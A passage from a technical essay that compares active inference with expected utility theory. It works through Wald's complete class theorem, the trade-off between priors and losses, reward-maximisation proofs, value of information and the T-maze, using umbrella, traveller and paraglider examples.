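A complete class is a set of rules that contains, for every rule outside it, one that dominates that rule. An essentially complete class need only contain one that is at least as good in every state. Wald proved that "under some weak conditions" the Bayes rules for all possible priors form an essentially complete class, so someone choosing a rule can ignore all the others without having to do worse in any state.

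The connection is closer when there are finitely many states. Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give the classical results that every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior, and that every rule that is Bayes for a prior giving every state positive probability is admissible. The second result can fail if the prior gives some state zero probability. For example, a walker who is certain of dry weather is indifferent between two options that have zero loss when it is dry, even if the first has a loss of 4 in the rain and the second a loss of 6. Both are Bayes rules for that prior, but the first dominates the second.

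Now take away the forecast, so that each rule is just an action, and add an umbrella and a taxi:

| Rule | Loss if dry | Loss if it rains | Bayes when the chance of dry weather is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go without | 0 | 4 | 3/4 or more |
| Umbrella | 1 | 1 | from 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Waterproofs | 4 | 0 | 1/4 or less |
| Taxi | 3 | 3 | never |

If p is the prior probability of dry weather, going without has an expected loss of 4(1 − p), the waterproofs have 4p, and the umbrella has 1 whatever p is. Going without is therefore best when p is above 3/4, the waterproofs are best when p is below 1/4, and the umbrella is best in between. The taxi is inadmissible because the umbrella dominates it. Admissibility is a low standard, though. Always going without is admissible even in a place where it rains every day, because every other option does worse on a dry day.

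### Where the prior comes from

The proof is easiest to see in a plot where each rule is a point, with its loss in dry weather on the horizontal axis and its loss in rain on the vertical axis. The walker can also pick a rule at random. A fair coin toss between going without and the waterproofs has an expected loss of 2 in either weather, which puts it halfway between their points. Random choices among all four rules fill in the four-sided figure with the rules at its corners. The figure is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Filling it in assumes that a gamble between rules is as good as the average of its parts, which the independence axiom supports in expected utility theory.

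For a given prior, points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line with slope −p/(1 − p). As this line moves up from the origin, the first points of the figure it touches are Bayes rules. With p = 1/2, the slope is −1 and the line first touches the figure at the umbrella. With p = 3/4, the slope is −3 and the line lies along the whole edge between the umbrella and going without, so both are Bayes rules.

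The proof of the theorem starts instead from an admissible rule. No other point of the figure lies below and to the left of this rule's point, since such a point would dominate it. The figure and this empty quadrant are both convex, so a straight line through the rule's point can separate them. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut through the quadrant, so it must have the slope that belongs to some prior. No rule has a lower expected loss under that prior. With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line. The prior comes from the shape of the figure, not from any assumption that the walker has beliefs about the weather.

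The theorem fails without random choices. If the walker has no umbrella, neither going without protection nor wearing the waterproofs dominates the taxi, because each has a loss of 4 in one kind of weather. But a coin toss between them does dominate it, and no prior makes the taxi best. The prior can also have to give some weather zero probability. If the figure had a curved edge, the only line touching its lowest point could be horizontal, which corresponds to certainty of rain. Rougier therefore slightly overstates the result by equating admissible rules with Bayes rules for positive priors.

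The theorem needs further conditions when there are infinitely many states. Suppose someone estimates a position on an endless line from one measurement with normally distributed error, with squared error as the loss. Reporting the measurement is admissible, but it is not a Bayes rule for any ordinary prior, because any such prior would pull the estimate towards some positions. Duanmu and Roy restore a general theorem by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities. A rule comes within an infinitesimal of the lowest expected loss for some such prior exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every state.

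### Trading beliefs against losses

Wald's theorem starts with given losses and shows that there is a prior to go with them. Someone who sees only the walker's choices doesn't know the losses, so they can't determine the prior from those choices either.

Suppose the walker thinks dry weather and rain equally likely. The expected losses are 2 for going without, 1 for the umbrella, 2 for the waterproofs and 3 for the taxi. Now triple every loss in dry weather and cut the odds of dry weather to a third, from 1:1 to 1:3, which makes its probability 1/4. The expected losses become 3, 1.5, 3 and 4.5, all one and a half times what they were, so the ranking stays the same. The choice depends only on the product of each state's probability and its losses.

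A walker who never goes out without waterproofs may expect rain or may hate getting wet, and the walker's choices fit both accounts. Forecasts don't help tell the accounts apart, because a forecast multiplies the odds of dry weather by the same factor in each. The odds in the account where the walker expects rain therefore remain a third of those in the other.

Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, including Friston, discuss this problem for experiments on people in *Observing the Observer (I)* (2010). They state that the pair of prior and loss behind a person's behaviour is "never unique", and that recovering it from behaviour alone is an ill-posed problem. They propose using prior knowledge about how the person perceives and what the person wants, then comparing candidate models by how well they explain the data, with a penalty for complexity.

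Expected utility theorists face the same difficulty. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* criticizes a standard way of separating utilities from probabilities, which is to assume that an outcome is equally good in every state. The division can matter in practice. An insurer whose clients can affect the chance of an accident may represent a client's present preferences correctly but divide them wrongly into probabilities and utilities. It may then mispredict what the client will prefer after new information, and might offer a policy that the client accepts but that creates the wrong incentives.

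### How active inference uses the theorem

Friston and colleagues (2012) accurately state the theorem as the claim that any admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function. The pair may not be unique, but they suggest that moving the costs into beliefs about state transitions resolves this duality between prior and costs "in one sense".

The theorem doesn't justify that move. A prior assigns one number to each state, while the losses also depend on the action. Shifting a factor of three from losses to probabilities can't make the losses from wearing waterproofs and going without them equal on a dry day. If all losses were zero, every decision rule would be a Bayes rule for every prior. The agent in the 2012 paper, whose beliefs already describe the best policy, still has surprise as its loss function.

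In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) apply the theorem to networks with a recurrent middle layer and an output layer that acts on the environment. They assume that neural activity and changes in connection strength both reduce a single cost function. They argue from the theorem that the network's decisions are optimal under some generative model with some priors, and that the network's cost function is equivalent to variational free energy under that model. They concede that the theorem doesn't specify the model's form, so they construct a model, a partially observable decision process with binary states, and match it to the network term by term. For example, a delayed signal that modifies the network's connections corresponds to the agent re-evaluating its past decisions.

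This construction is the substantive result, and it does not follow from the theorem. A Bayes decision rule only maps observations to actions, so a network could follow one without representing any probabilities. A network that reduces its cost function step by step can also get stuck at a poor solution and never reach an admissible rule.

The theorem may also cover only one part of active inference. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues connect one part of expected free energy, expected cost, with Bayesian decision theory, and the other, expected information gain, with the theory of optimal experimental design. Wald's theorem belongs to decision theory, and adding a reward for information can lead an agent to a rule that the theorem excludes.

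Suppose the walker thinks dry weather and rain equally likely and can pay 0.05 for a forecast that is right seven times in ten. The forecast changes the chance of dry weather to either 0.7 or 0.3, and the umbrella is still best in both cases. Buying the forecast and then taking the umbrella has a loss of 1.05 whatever the weather, so taking the umbrella without paying dominates it. If losses are measured in nats, an agent that judges the purchase by its one-step G will still pay, because the forecast carries 0.082 nats of information about the weather, which is more than the price. Buying the forecast and then taking the umbrella is not a Bayes rule under any prior over the weather unless the loss function also counts what the agent knows.

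### What kind of optimality, and whose prior?

Even where the theorem applies, it represents behaviour as minimizing expected loss, which is the same as maximizing expected utility. So if the theorem is evidence that one theory contains the other, it is evidence that expected utility theory contains active inference. Expected utility theorists also use the theorem. *Choosing how to choose* (2025) uses a version of it to show that, under certain conditions, if a way of choosing does not agree with expected utility maximization under any probability distribution, some alternative that agrees with it under at least one is better in every state.

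The theorem's prior is also the wrong kind of distribution to represent an active inference agent's goals. The walker's prior is the probability of dry weather, while the losses represent the dislike of getting soaked. One can write those losses as log preference probabilities, but the preference distribution is then an input to the theorem, which supplies only the beliefs.

### Any behaviour at all

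Later papers often drop the word "admissible". *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) states the theorem for "any pair of behaviours and preferences". *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* applies it to "any behavior", including behaviour that harms the person. The taxi is a counterexample because, given the walker's losses, no prior over the weather makes it optimal.

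A modeller can defend the broader claim by redefining the states. Suppose a walker wears waterproofs when the forecast is dry and goes without them when it predicts rain. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, this rule has a risk of 3.2 in either weather and is dominated by following the forecast. But the modeller can define each state by both the weather and the forecast, with no fixed connection between them. A prior that gives all its weight to states in which the forecast is wrong then makes the walker's rule optimal, with an expected loss of zero. Even taking the taxi becomes optimal if the modeller adds a likely enough state in which a stranger rewards everyone who arrives by taxi.

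With this much freedom, some prior will fit any behaviour, so the fit is not evidence about the agent. The theorem rules something out only if the modeller fixes the states, the losses and the probabilities of observations before looking at the behaviour. The same concern applies to *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (Isomura, 2024), which keeps the admissibility condition but extends the match between networks and Bayesian inference to Turing machines, and therefore to every algorithm. In one simulation, a network learned to imitate the addition of 16-digit binary numbers from images of handwritten digits. It is informative that the network learned this task, but if every algorithm has a Bayesian description, finding one for this network adds no information.

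*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* makes a similar charge against the free energy principle, calling it "an unfalsifiable tautology". Being unfalsifiable is a fault in an explanation of someone's behaviour, though not in a theorem. Millidge (2020), in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle*, proposes judging a principle that can fit anything by how parsimonious its descriptions are. The same test works for individual priors. The prior "forecasts are always wrong" briefly describes the contrary walker and predicts what the walker will do tomorrow, whereas a prior that the modeller has to revise after every choice predicts nothing.

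### A common language

Defenders of active inference know about this objection. In *Computational psychiatry*, Friston grants that one could read the theorem as a licence for Bayesian "just so" stories, but he thinks a clinician could use it to describe a patient by the prior beliefs that would make the patient's behaviour optimal. Parr, Rees and Friston (2018), in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, call such beliefs a "common currency". Researchers can rewrite models that don't involve Bayesian inference as Bayesian decision processes, and then compare patients across these models.

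Their review shows how this could work for visual neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space, usually after a stroke. Parr and colleagues list three abnormalities that could produce it: a faulty mapping between where the patient looks and what is there, a biased prior over outcomes, and a biased prior over plans. They associate each with damage to a different part of the brain. The behaviour alone might fit all three, but a brain scan could help decide between them. The Bayesian description is then a claim that anatomical evidence could support or refute.

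A common language is worth having, but prior beliefs provide one only if everyone holds the losses fixed. Otherwise, one clinician could describe a patient as expecting disaster and another could describe the same patient as dreading it, and they might recommend different treatments. Expected utility theory already provides a complete language, with both a prior and a loss function.

The theorem supports only the first of the four senses in which the two might be one theory, that each can represent the behaviour the other can. Even this support is limited to admissible rules. The theorem guarantees a prior for each rule separately, so it provides no fixed translation between the theories. It also leaves losses as a separate input. Different pairs of prior and loss fit the same choices, so two researchers who both rely on the theorem can still disagree about what the agent will do when the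 losses change.

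## Proofs about when the two theories choose the same action

A stricter test is to fix the translation between the theories first, then check whether they choose the same action in every problem. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) did this with the log translation in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They took decision problems with known rewards, built an active inference agent's preferences from those rewards, and proved under what conditions the agent earns the highest possible average reward.

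### The limit of strong preferences

Their simplest problem is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, actions and steps. The agent sees which state it is in, and it knows the transition probabilities and the reward R(s) of each state. Ambiguity is therefore zero, and G is just the risk, the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. The preference distribution is proportional to exp(β × R(s)), where β is the inverse temperature. Substituting this into the risk gives

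G(a) = −β × E[ R(s) ] − H[ Q(s | a) ] + ln Z

Since ln Z is the same for every action, the agent maximizes β times the expected reward plus the entropy of the states it predicts. The reward term grows with β, but the entropy of N possible states never exceeds ln N. Any advantage in expected reward therefore outweighs the entropy once β is large enough. Da Costa and colleagues conclude that as β goes to infinity, every action sequence that minimizes G also maximizes expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks the one with the most entropy, which they describe as keeping options open.

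Carrying the umbrella has one more unit of expected utility than leaving it at home, but leaving it at home has 0.673 nats more entropy. A walker who minimizes risk therefore takes the umbrella when β is above 0.673. This is why the walker left it at home with β = 0.2 and took it with β = 1.

The theorem is about the limit of the agent's choices as β goes to infinity. Taking the limit of its preferences first would not give the same result. In that limit, the walker's preference distribution puts all its probability on being dry with free hands. Both actions can lead to some other outcome, which has zero probability under that distribution, so G is infinite for both and the walker has no basis for choosing between them.

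In a single problem with finitely many actions, the choices stop changing once β exceeds some finite value. Any β above ln N divided by the smallest gap in expected reward is enough. But no finite β is enough for every problem, because the gap between two actions can be arbitrarily small. Expected utility maximization is therefore a limit that active inference agents can approach, but no single agent reaches it in all problems.

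### More than one step, and hidden states

The standard form of active inference gives every fixed sequence of actions a score G and a weight of exp(−G), then picks the first action whose sequences have the largest total weight. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit this choice is optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further.

Suppose a traveller can walk home, for a reward of 0.6, or board a train that is equally likely to stop in the east or the west of town. From the east station, the red bus goes home and the blue bus goes to the depot. From the west station, it is the other way round. Getting home by bus has a reward of 1, and the depot has a reward of 0. A fixed sequence specifies the bus before the traveller knows the station, so "train, then red bus" and "train, then blue bus" each have an expected reward of 0.5. With a large β, the standard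 scheme therefore selects walking. But a traveller who chooses the bus after seeing the station will always get home, so taking the train has an expected reward of 1.

When β is finite, adding up weights can also lead the agent to choose a first action that doesn't start the best sequence. Suppose β = 1, action A has two continuations that each have a G of 1, and action B has one with a G of 0.5 and one with a G of 5. The total weights are 0.736 for A and 0.613 for B, so the agent picks A, although the best sequence starts with B.

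Sophisticated inference removes both problems by scoring an action together with the best response to each state it might lead to:

G(a | s) = KL[ Q(s′ | a, s) ‖ C(s′) ] + E[ G(a′ | s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the lowest G in that state. The agent starts from the last step and works back. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β goes to infinity this procedure coincides with backward induction, so it maximizes expected reward over any finite number of steps.

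If the states are hidden, G also includes ambiguity, and the theorem needs one more condition. The agent's beliefs must equal the exact ones that Bayes' rule gives, which happens when variational free energy reaches its minimum. This condition is needed because the agent calculates expected reward from its beliefs, so if they are inaccurate, it maximizes the wrong average. The agent now breaks ties by choosing the sequence with the highest entropy of future states minus the ambiguity.

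Working versions depart from these conditions. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) limits its search to outcomes and actions whose probability is above a threshold, such as 1/16. When planning, the agent therefore ignores what it could do after an outcome with a probability of 1/20, even if that outcome leads to disaster. The recursion also averages over the agent's later actions, weighted by how likely it is to take them, so at a finite temperature the agent takes its own future mistakes into account. All of the theorems assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and the rewards.

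### A lottery better than either prize

At a finite temperature, entropy can affect the choice even between actions with different expected utilities. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, describe the log translation as the foundation for active inference. Pragmatic value, like expected utility, is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so an equal mixture of two lotteries scores the average of their scores. But when the agent sees the state, G also contains the entropy of the predictions, which is not linear, because a mixture of two different lotteries always has more entropy than the average of their entropies.

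The simplest case has two outcomes, A and B, each with a preference probability of 1/2. Getting either one for certain has a G of ln 2, or about 0.693. A fair lottery between them matches the preferences exactly and has a G of 0, so the agent strictly prefers the lottery to either outcome for certain. No utility function over A and B allows this, because the lottery's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and can't be greater than both.

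This violates the independence axiom. The agent is indifferent between A and B. Mixing each half and half with B turns A into the fair lottery and leaves B unchanged. Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between the lottery and B, but the agent strictly prefers the lottery.

The violation depends on where chance enters the agent's model. In this example, the lottery settles a hidden state and the agent then sees which state it is in. Suppose instead that the agent knows the state, and the state produces observation A or B at random. The risk is still 0, but the ambiguity is 0.693, so the lottery now scores the same as either prize. In general, for a one-step choice,

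G(a) = −β × EU(a) − epistemic value + ln Z

The two theories therefore rank actions the same way at every temperature if all the available actions have the same epistemic value, as they do when the agent has nothing to learn. If epistemic values differ, the theories still agree on a pair of actions when the same action has both the higher expected utility and the higher epistemic value, or when the difference in β × EU is larger than the difference in epistemic value.

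People violate independence too, as in Allais's example, where they usually choose a sure $2,400 over the first lottery but a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. Active inference doesn't explain these choices. Suppose an agent sees what it has won, and let d be the pragmatic value of the sure $2,400 minus that of the first lottery. Pragmatic value is linear in the probabilities, so d is also the pragmatic value of the 34% chance of $2,400 minus that of the 33% chance of $2,500. The sure $2,400 has no entropy and the first lottery has 0.686 nats, so the agent takes the sure money only if d is above 0.686. In the second pair the entropies are 0.641 and 0.634 nats, so the agent takes the 33% chance of $2,500 only if d is below −0.007. No preference distribution satisfies both conditions. If d is between these values, the agent makes the opposite choices, taking the lottery in the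 first pair and the 34% chance of $2,400 in the second.

Da Costa and colleagues associate minimizing risk with risk-averse decisions in behavioural economics. But for given utilities, the entropy term can only favour the less predictable option.

G, in the form used in these theorems, doesn't reward a balance of states over time. This weakens a defense that could be made of the agent's preference for the lottery, which is that C is a target for how its states should be distributed. An animal may need to be awake half the time and asleep half the time, for example, and being awake for certain matches that poorly. But over two steps, being awake and then asleep for certain has a G of 1.386, the same as being awake for certain both times. Only an animal that can't predict whether it will be awake reaches 0. Expected utility theory can represent a wish for balance directly, by giving utility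 to whole days instead of single moments.

### How strong the preferences have to be

Suppose an agent can have a utility of 1 for certain, or an even chance of 1.2 or 0. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.6, so an expected utility maximizer chooses the certain option at any positive scale of utility. An active inference agent that sees the outcome also gives weight to entropy. If β is the scale of its utilities, the certain option is better by 0.4β in expected utility, while the lottery has 0.693 nats more entropy. The agent therefore chooses the lottery when β is below about 1.73 and the certain option when β is above it.

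| Inverse temperature | G of the sure thing | G of the lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.073 | 0.420 | Lottery |
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.658 | Lottery |
| 1.73 | 0.952 | 0.952 | Either |
| 2 | 0.966 | 1.073 | Sure thing |
| 10 | 2.127 | 5.434 | Sure thing |

Changing the inverse temperature β can reverse how the agent ranks actions, which changing the precision γ never does. β also limits how much expected utility an agent can lose by minimizing G, to (ln N)/β units in a one-step choice with N possible outcomes. With two outcomes and β = 10, the limit is about 0.07 units. So if someone's preferences are strong (β is large), a few choices between outcomes of very different value won't show which theory describes them. Options that are close in utility but differ in how much the person expects to learn are a better test.

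### The paraglider

*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) uses a different example to argue that active inference does not contain expected utility theory. A paraglider can try to climb either a 1-kilometre mountain, with a 0.6 probability of success, or a 1.5-kilometre mountain, with a 0.4 probability of success. Failure on either mountain leaves the paraglider in a chasm at height 0.

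If the height is the reward, both attempts have an expected reward of 0.6. They also have the same entropy, 0.673 nats, because each has one outcome with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.4. An active inference agent whose preferences are proportional to the exponential of height is therefore indifferent. An expected utility maximizer need not be, because utility doesn't have to be proportional to height. If utility is the square root of height, the lower mountain has the higher expected utility, 0.6 compared with 0.49. If utility is the square of height, the higher mountain does, with 0.9 compared with 0.6.

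If active inference must take its preferences from a given reward, the example refutes the claim that it contains expected utility theory. But the mathematics doesn't require this. If we build the preference distribution from the square root of height instead, the active inference agent also picks the lower mountain. Because the entropies are equal, the two theories agree here for every utility function. Kuhn considers building preferences this way but doubts that agent-specific utilities fit the physicalist philosophy behind active inference. Modellers already choose preferences by hand, however, as Friston and his colleagues did in their 2013 simulation of low and high offers.

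Kuhn also states that the two accounts pick the same optimal action only if utility is a positive affine transformation of the reward, meaning the reward times a positive number, plus a constant. Adding a constant does not change the choice, but this condition does not guarantee agreement, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, which can switch the choice from the lottery to the sure thing.

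The two theories disagree more deeply if the paraglider can also climb a 1.2-kilometre hill for certain. With β = 1 and height as the reward, the hill contributes 1.2 to the quantity the active inference agent maximizes, while each mountain contributes 0.6 + 0.673 = 1.273. The agent therefore prefers either mountain to the hill, even the 1-kilometre one, where success would leave it lower than the hill would. No expected utility maximizer that prefers more height to less would choose the 1-kilometre mountain over the hill, whatever the shape of its utility function. The active inference agent chooses the hill only when β is above 1.12.

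### Rewards that depend on the policy

In their theorems, Da Costa and colleagues score each action separately, given the current state. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, score whole policies instead. At each step, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and so determines the joint probability of each state and action. Expected reward is the sum of these joint probabilities, weighted by reward. Under a fixed model of the world, G is also a weighted sum of them, minus the entropy of the agent's state at each step.

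Negative entropy is a convex function, so its value for a mixture is never above the average of its values for the parts. The probabilities that policies can produce form a convex set. Milosevic and colleagues use these two facts to prove that minimizing G is a convex Markov decision process, which generalizes the ordinary kind, where the objective is linear. Convexity makes the problem tractable because any policy that no small change can improve is optimal. Their algorithm solves a series of reward problems, updating the rewards after each, and the gap between its G and the lowest possible G shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds.

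But the problem has no global value function of the kind that backward induction calculates. The local reward for arriving in a state is the log of its preference probability, minus the log of the probability that the current policy leads there, minus 1. Suppose the agent can move freely to A or B, each with a preference probability of 1/2. If it goes to A nine times in ten, the reward is −1.59 for A and 0.61 for B. If it instead goes to B nine times in ten, the rewards are reversed. The rewards are equal only when the agent goes to each state half the time.

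The best policy here is to choose at random, which gives a G of 0 instead of 0.693. By contrast, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic best policy. The two definitions of G also give different results. If each action is scored separately, going to A and going to B both score 0.693, and tossing a coin to choose between them scores their average, which is also 0.693. So an agent that scores actions can benefit from randomness only when it comes from the environment, while an agent that scores policies can also benefit from randomizing its own choices.

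Milosevic and colleagues point out that, over an infinite future, one can either calculate the entropy at each step and then average over time, or average the probabilities over time and then calculate the entropy. For an animal that strictly alternates between waking and sleeping, the first method gives zero entropy and the second gives the maximum for two states. The problem remains a convex Markov decision process only under the second method.

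Rosas and colleagues help explain why there is no value function. They identify three conditions that together make backward induction possible: a summary of the past is enough to predict what each action will lead to, the return from a course of events breaks down step by step, and the way of averaging over uncertainty is compatible with both. When G scores whole policies, the second condition fails because the return from a course of events depends on how likely the policy made it. They add that enlarging the state can often restore the recursion.

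### Counting beliefs among the outcomes

Someone who thinks the theories are one can similarly expand what counts as an outcome. In the example with A and B, an outcome would include both what the agent predicted and what it got, and its utility would be ln C(o) − ln Q(o | a). Getting A when A was certain then has a utility of −0.693, and getting A when B was just as likely has a utility of 0. The expected utility of each action is −G, so an agent that minimizes G maximizes expected utility. Some expected utility theorists defend Allais's choices in the same way, by distinguishing winning nothing from winning nothing after giving up a sure $2,400.

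The agent now fits the formula for expected utility, but we can no longer derive that formula from the choices it could face. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to all lotteries over the outcomes, including an even chance of "A, when A was certain" or "B, when B was certain". An agent that knows the odds can't face this lottery, because neither prize would be certain. Mixing two options now changes the prizes, so independence no longer rules out preferring an even chance of A or B to getting either one for certain.

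Still, the utilities follow one rule in every problem, so this is a fixed translation, and it extends to several steps. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the reward for taking action a from belief state b:

r(b, a) = E[ ln C(o) ] + I(b, a)

I(b, a) is the information about the hidden state that the agent expects from its next observation. Sophisticated inference with this reward, and with the best action at each later step, has the recursion

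V(b) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + E[ V(b′) ] }

where b′ is the belief state after the observation. Each pair of belief and action has one number attached to it, and the agent maximizes the expected sum. This is an ordinary decision problem over belief states, like the one Kaelbling and colleagues solved, with an unusual reward. Friston and colleagues note the resemblance themselves, and add that their recursion works with functions of beliefs where the usual one works with functions of states.

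Wei proves that the reward from G is concave in the agent's belief, so an uncertain agent's expected reward can be higher than the average of what it would expect if it knew the state. In Kaelbling and colleagues' problems, the two are always equal. For example, the animal's reward for entering the first burrow would be −0.362 if it knew that the burrow was warm and −1.471 if it knew that the burrow was cold. The average is −0.916, but the animal's reward when it doesn't know is −0.548, because it still has something to learn. According to Wei, the pursuit of information can therefore distract an agent from its task.

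Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, prove the equivalence for problems in which the agent makes some observations, each with a utility penalty, and then commits to a final action. They extend the proof to problems in which the agent also moves around, as long as gathering information doesn't change the hidden state. In the basic version, each observation earns the agent utility equal to the expected fall in the entropy of its belief, and these amounts add up to the starting entropy minus the expected final entropy. For example, an engineer looking for one faulty part among four equally likely candidates starts with 1.386 nats of uncertainty and earns 1.386 in total for becoming certain, whatever the order of the tests. The agent is therefore an expected utility maximizer that loses one unit of utility for every nat of uncertainty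 left when it commits.

When hidden states can change, the utility no longer depends only on the final belief. Suppose an agent can toss a coin and look at it as often as it likes. It gains 0.693 for each toss, even though after each look it is only as certain about the coin as it was before the toss. To represent this as expected utility, we have to assign utility to each time the agent learns the result.

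Cooper and Velasquez present the result as a way to avoid tuning, because measuring both parts of G in nats fixes the weight of information at 1. But they use the rewards as given, so the influence of information on choice still depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards and costs by ten has the same effect on choice as cutting the weight to 0.1. Their agent also gets no information reward for its final action. If that action were the choice between A, B and the fair lottery, and A and B had equal rewards, the agent would be indifferent among all three. The equivalence therefore applies to a version of G that lacks the preference for lotteries that separates the theories in the simplest case.

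Enlarging the outcomes works less well for the standard form of active inference. Wei shows that this form is also a decision process over beliefs, but its beliefs move forward by prediction alone, as if the agent would observe nothing on the way. The traveller in the earlier example therefore undervalues the train. A reward for information can make up for this. Any bonus above 0.1 for learning the station would get the traveller onto the train, and a traveller who plans again on arrival would then board the right bus. Wei's main result is that epistemic value acts as such a bonus and moves the policy of an agent that plans without expecting to learn closer to the best possible one. But the bonus need not equal the value of the information. Measured in units of reward, it shrinks as β grows, so the traveller still walks when β is large.

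The reply succeeds for sophisticated inference, but it makes active inference the narrower theory. β sets the exchange rate between information and utility, with one nat worth 1/β units of utility. An expected utility theory that allows utilities over beliefs can have any rate, including zero for an agent that cares only about outcomes and a negative rate for one that would rather not know. Sophisticated inference allows only positive rates, which approach zero as β goes to infinity. Friston and colleagues draw a similar contrast with Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which also plans over beliefs but allows any reward function, and they argue that their objective follows from first principles. The restriction can be a strength, because a theory that restricts how agents value information makes predictions that a theory allowing any value does not.

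## How each theory accounts for exploration

An agent explores when it acts to find something out, for example by checking a forecast or looking under a cup. Expected utility theory has no separate term for exploration. An agent that maximizes expected utility explores because what it learns may lead it to a better choice later. In active inference, G includes the information itself as a benefit, whether or not the agent ever uses it.

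### What an answer is worth

Suppose the walker can hear a forecast before deciding about the umbrella, and the forecast is right 80% of the time. Without it, the chance of rain is still 0.6 and the best choice is to take the umbrella, for a utility of 5. The forecast predicts dry weather with probability 0.44, and the probability of dry weather is then 0.727. Leaving the umbrella at home has a utility of 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, so its expected utility after a dry forecast is 7.27. After a rain forecast, taking the umbrella is still best, with a utility of 5. Hearing the forecast first therefore gives an expected utility of 0.44 × 7.27 + 0.56 × 5 = 6, so the forecast is worth one unit of utility.

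Wei takes the general definition from the decision theorist Ronald Howard, who published it in 1966. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from being able to choose after an observation instead of before it:

VOI = Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ EU(a | o) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here EU(a | o) is the expected utility of action a once the agent has observed o. The value of the information is never negative. The agent could ignore the observation and take a*, the action that is best without it. The average of EU(a* | o) over all observations is EU(a*), because the agent's updated beliefs average out to its original belief. Picking the best action for each observation does at least as well as always taking a*. If a* is still best after every possible observation, the two terms are equal and the information has no value.

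For example, if a forecast is right 55% of the time, the chance of dry weather after it predicts dry weather is only 0.449, so the walker takes the umbrella whatever the forecast. For this walker, a forecast has no value unless it is right more than 60% of the time.

The argument assumes that looking doesn't reduce the agent's utility and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. If looking does reduce utility, the agent looks when the value of the information exceeds that loss.

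Over several steps, the same comparison applies to an agent that plans from belief states. Let b be its present belief, b′ its belief after an observation o, and b̄ the belief it would have at the next step if it observed nothing. An agent that expects to learn gives its belief the value

V(b) = maxₐ { EU(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) }

whereas an agent that plans as if it will never observe anything again uses

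V₀(b) = maxₐ { EU(b, a) + V₀(b̄) }

Wei proves that V is at least as high as V₀ for every belief, and that the same holds for each possible first action. The difference is the value of everything the agent will be able to learn. It comes entirely from the utilities of outcomes, with no bonus for exploring.

### What the same answer is worth in nats

Epistemic value, the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, does not depend on the walker's utilities. It is 0.186 nats for the forecast that is right 80% of the time and 0.005 nats for the one that is right 55% of the time. If all the walker's utilities were multiplied by ten, the better forecast would be worth ten units of utility instead of one, but its epistemic value would still be 0.186 nats.

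Some active inference researchers have called epistemic value "the value of information", which is confusing because the two quantities are different. Wei proves that, for a single decision, the value of information is at most the largest possible size of the reward times √(2I), where I is the epistemic value. An observation that carries no information therefore can't improve any decision, though one that carries a great deal of information can still be useless.

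### The T-maze

The standard test of exploration in active inference is a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward of 1 and the other a punishment of −1, and the reward is equally likely to be in either arm. A cue at the foot of the T shows which arm holds the reward. The agent starts in the centre, has two moves, and can't leave an arm once it has entered.

In a 2022 comparison, Sajid and colleagues claim that an expected utility agent does badly here because it is "indifferent about going to the cue location or remaining at the central location". Kuhn replies that the agent is choosing between two lotteries. Gambling on an arm has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Going to the cue first and then entering the correct arm has an expected utility of 1. An expected utility agent that plans ahead therefore goes to the cue, which has a value of information of 1.

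The indifference that Sajid and colleagues describe is what we would expect from an agent that fixes both moves at the start. For such an agent, "cue, then left" and "wait, then left" both have an expected utility of 0, because it has to name the arm before it sees the cue. The traveller who undervalued the train had the same problem. So the contrast in the T-maze may come from how the agents plan, and we can check this by calculating both parts of G for both kinds of planning. Suppose that the agent gets its reward or punishment on entering an arm and observes nothing further:

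| Plan | Expected utility, moves fixed in advance | Expected utility, second move chosen after looking | Information in nats, moves fixed in advance | Information in nats, second move chosen after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm at once | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Wait, then enter an arm | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Visit the cue, then enter an arm | 0 | 1 | 1.386 | 0.693 |

Entering an arm reveals the reward's location just as well as the cue does, but too late for the agent to use the information. The standard active inference agent scores fixed sequences of actions. When a sequence visits the cue first, the agent counts these 0.693 nats of information twice, because it predicts its second step as if it had learned nothing from the cue. This double counting leads it to visit the cue. It then plans again with its updated belief and enters the correct arm.

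In sophisticated inference, the agent learns 0.693 nats in total whichever plan it picks, so information gain doesn't affect its choice. Like the expected utility agent, it visits the cue because doing so raises its expected reward from 0 to 1. The T-maze is therefore a good test of whether an agent plans ahead, but it does little to distinguish the two theories.

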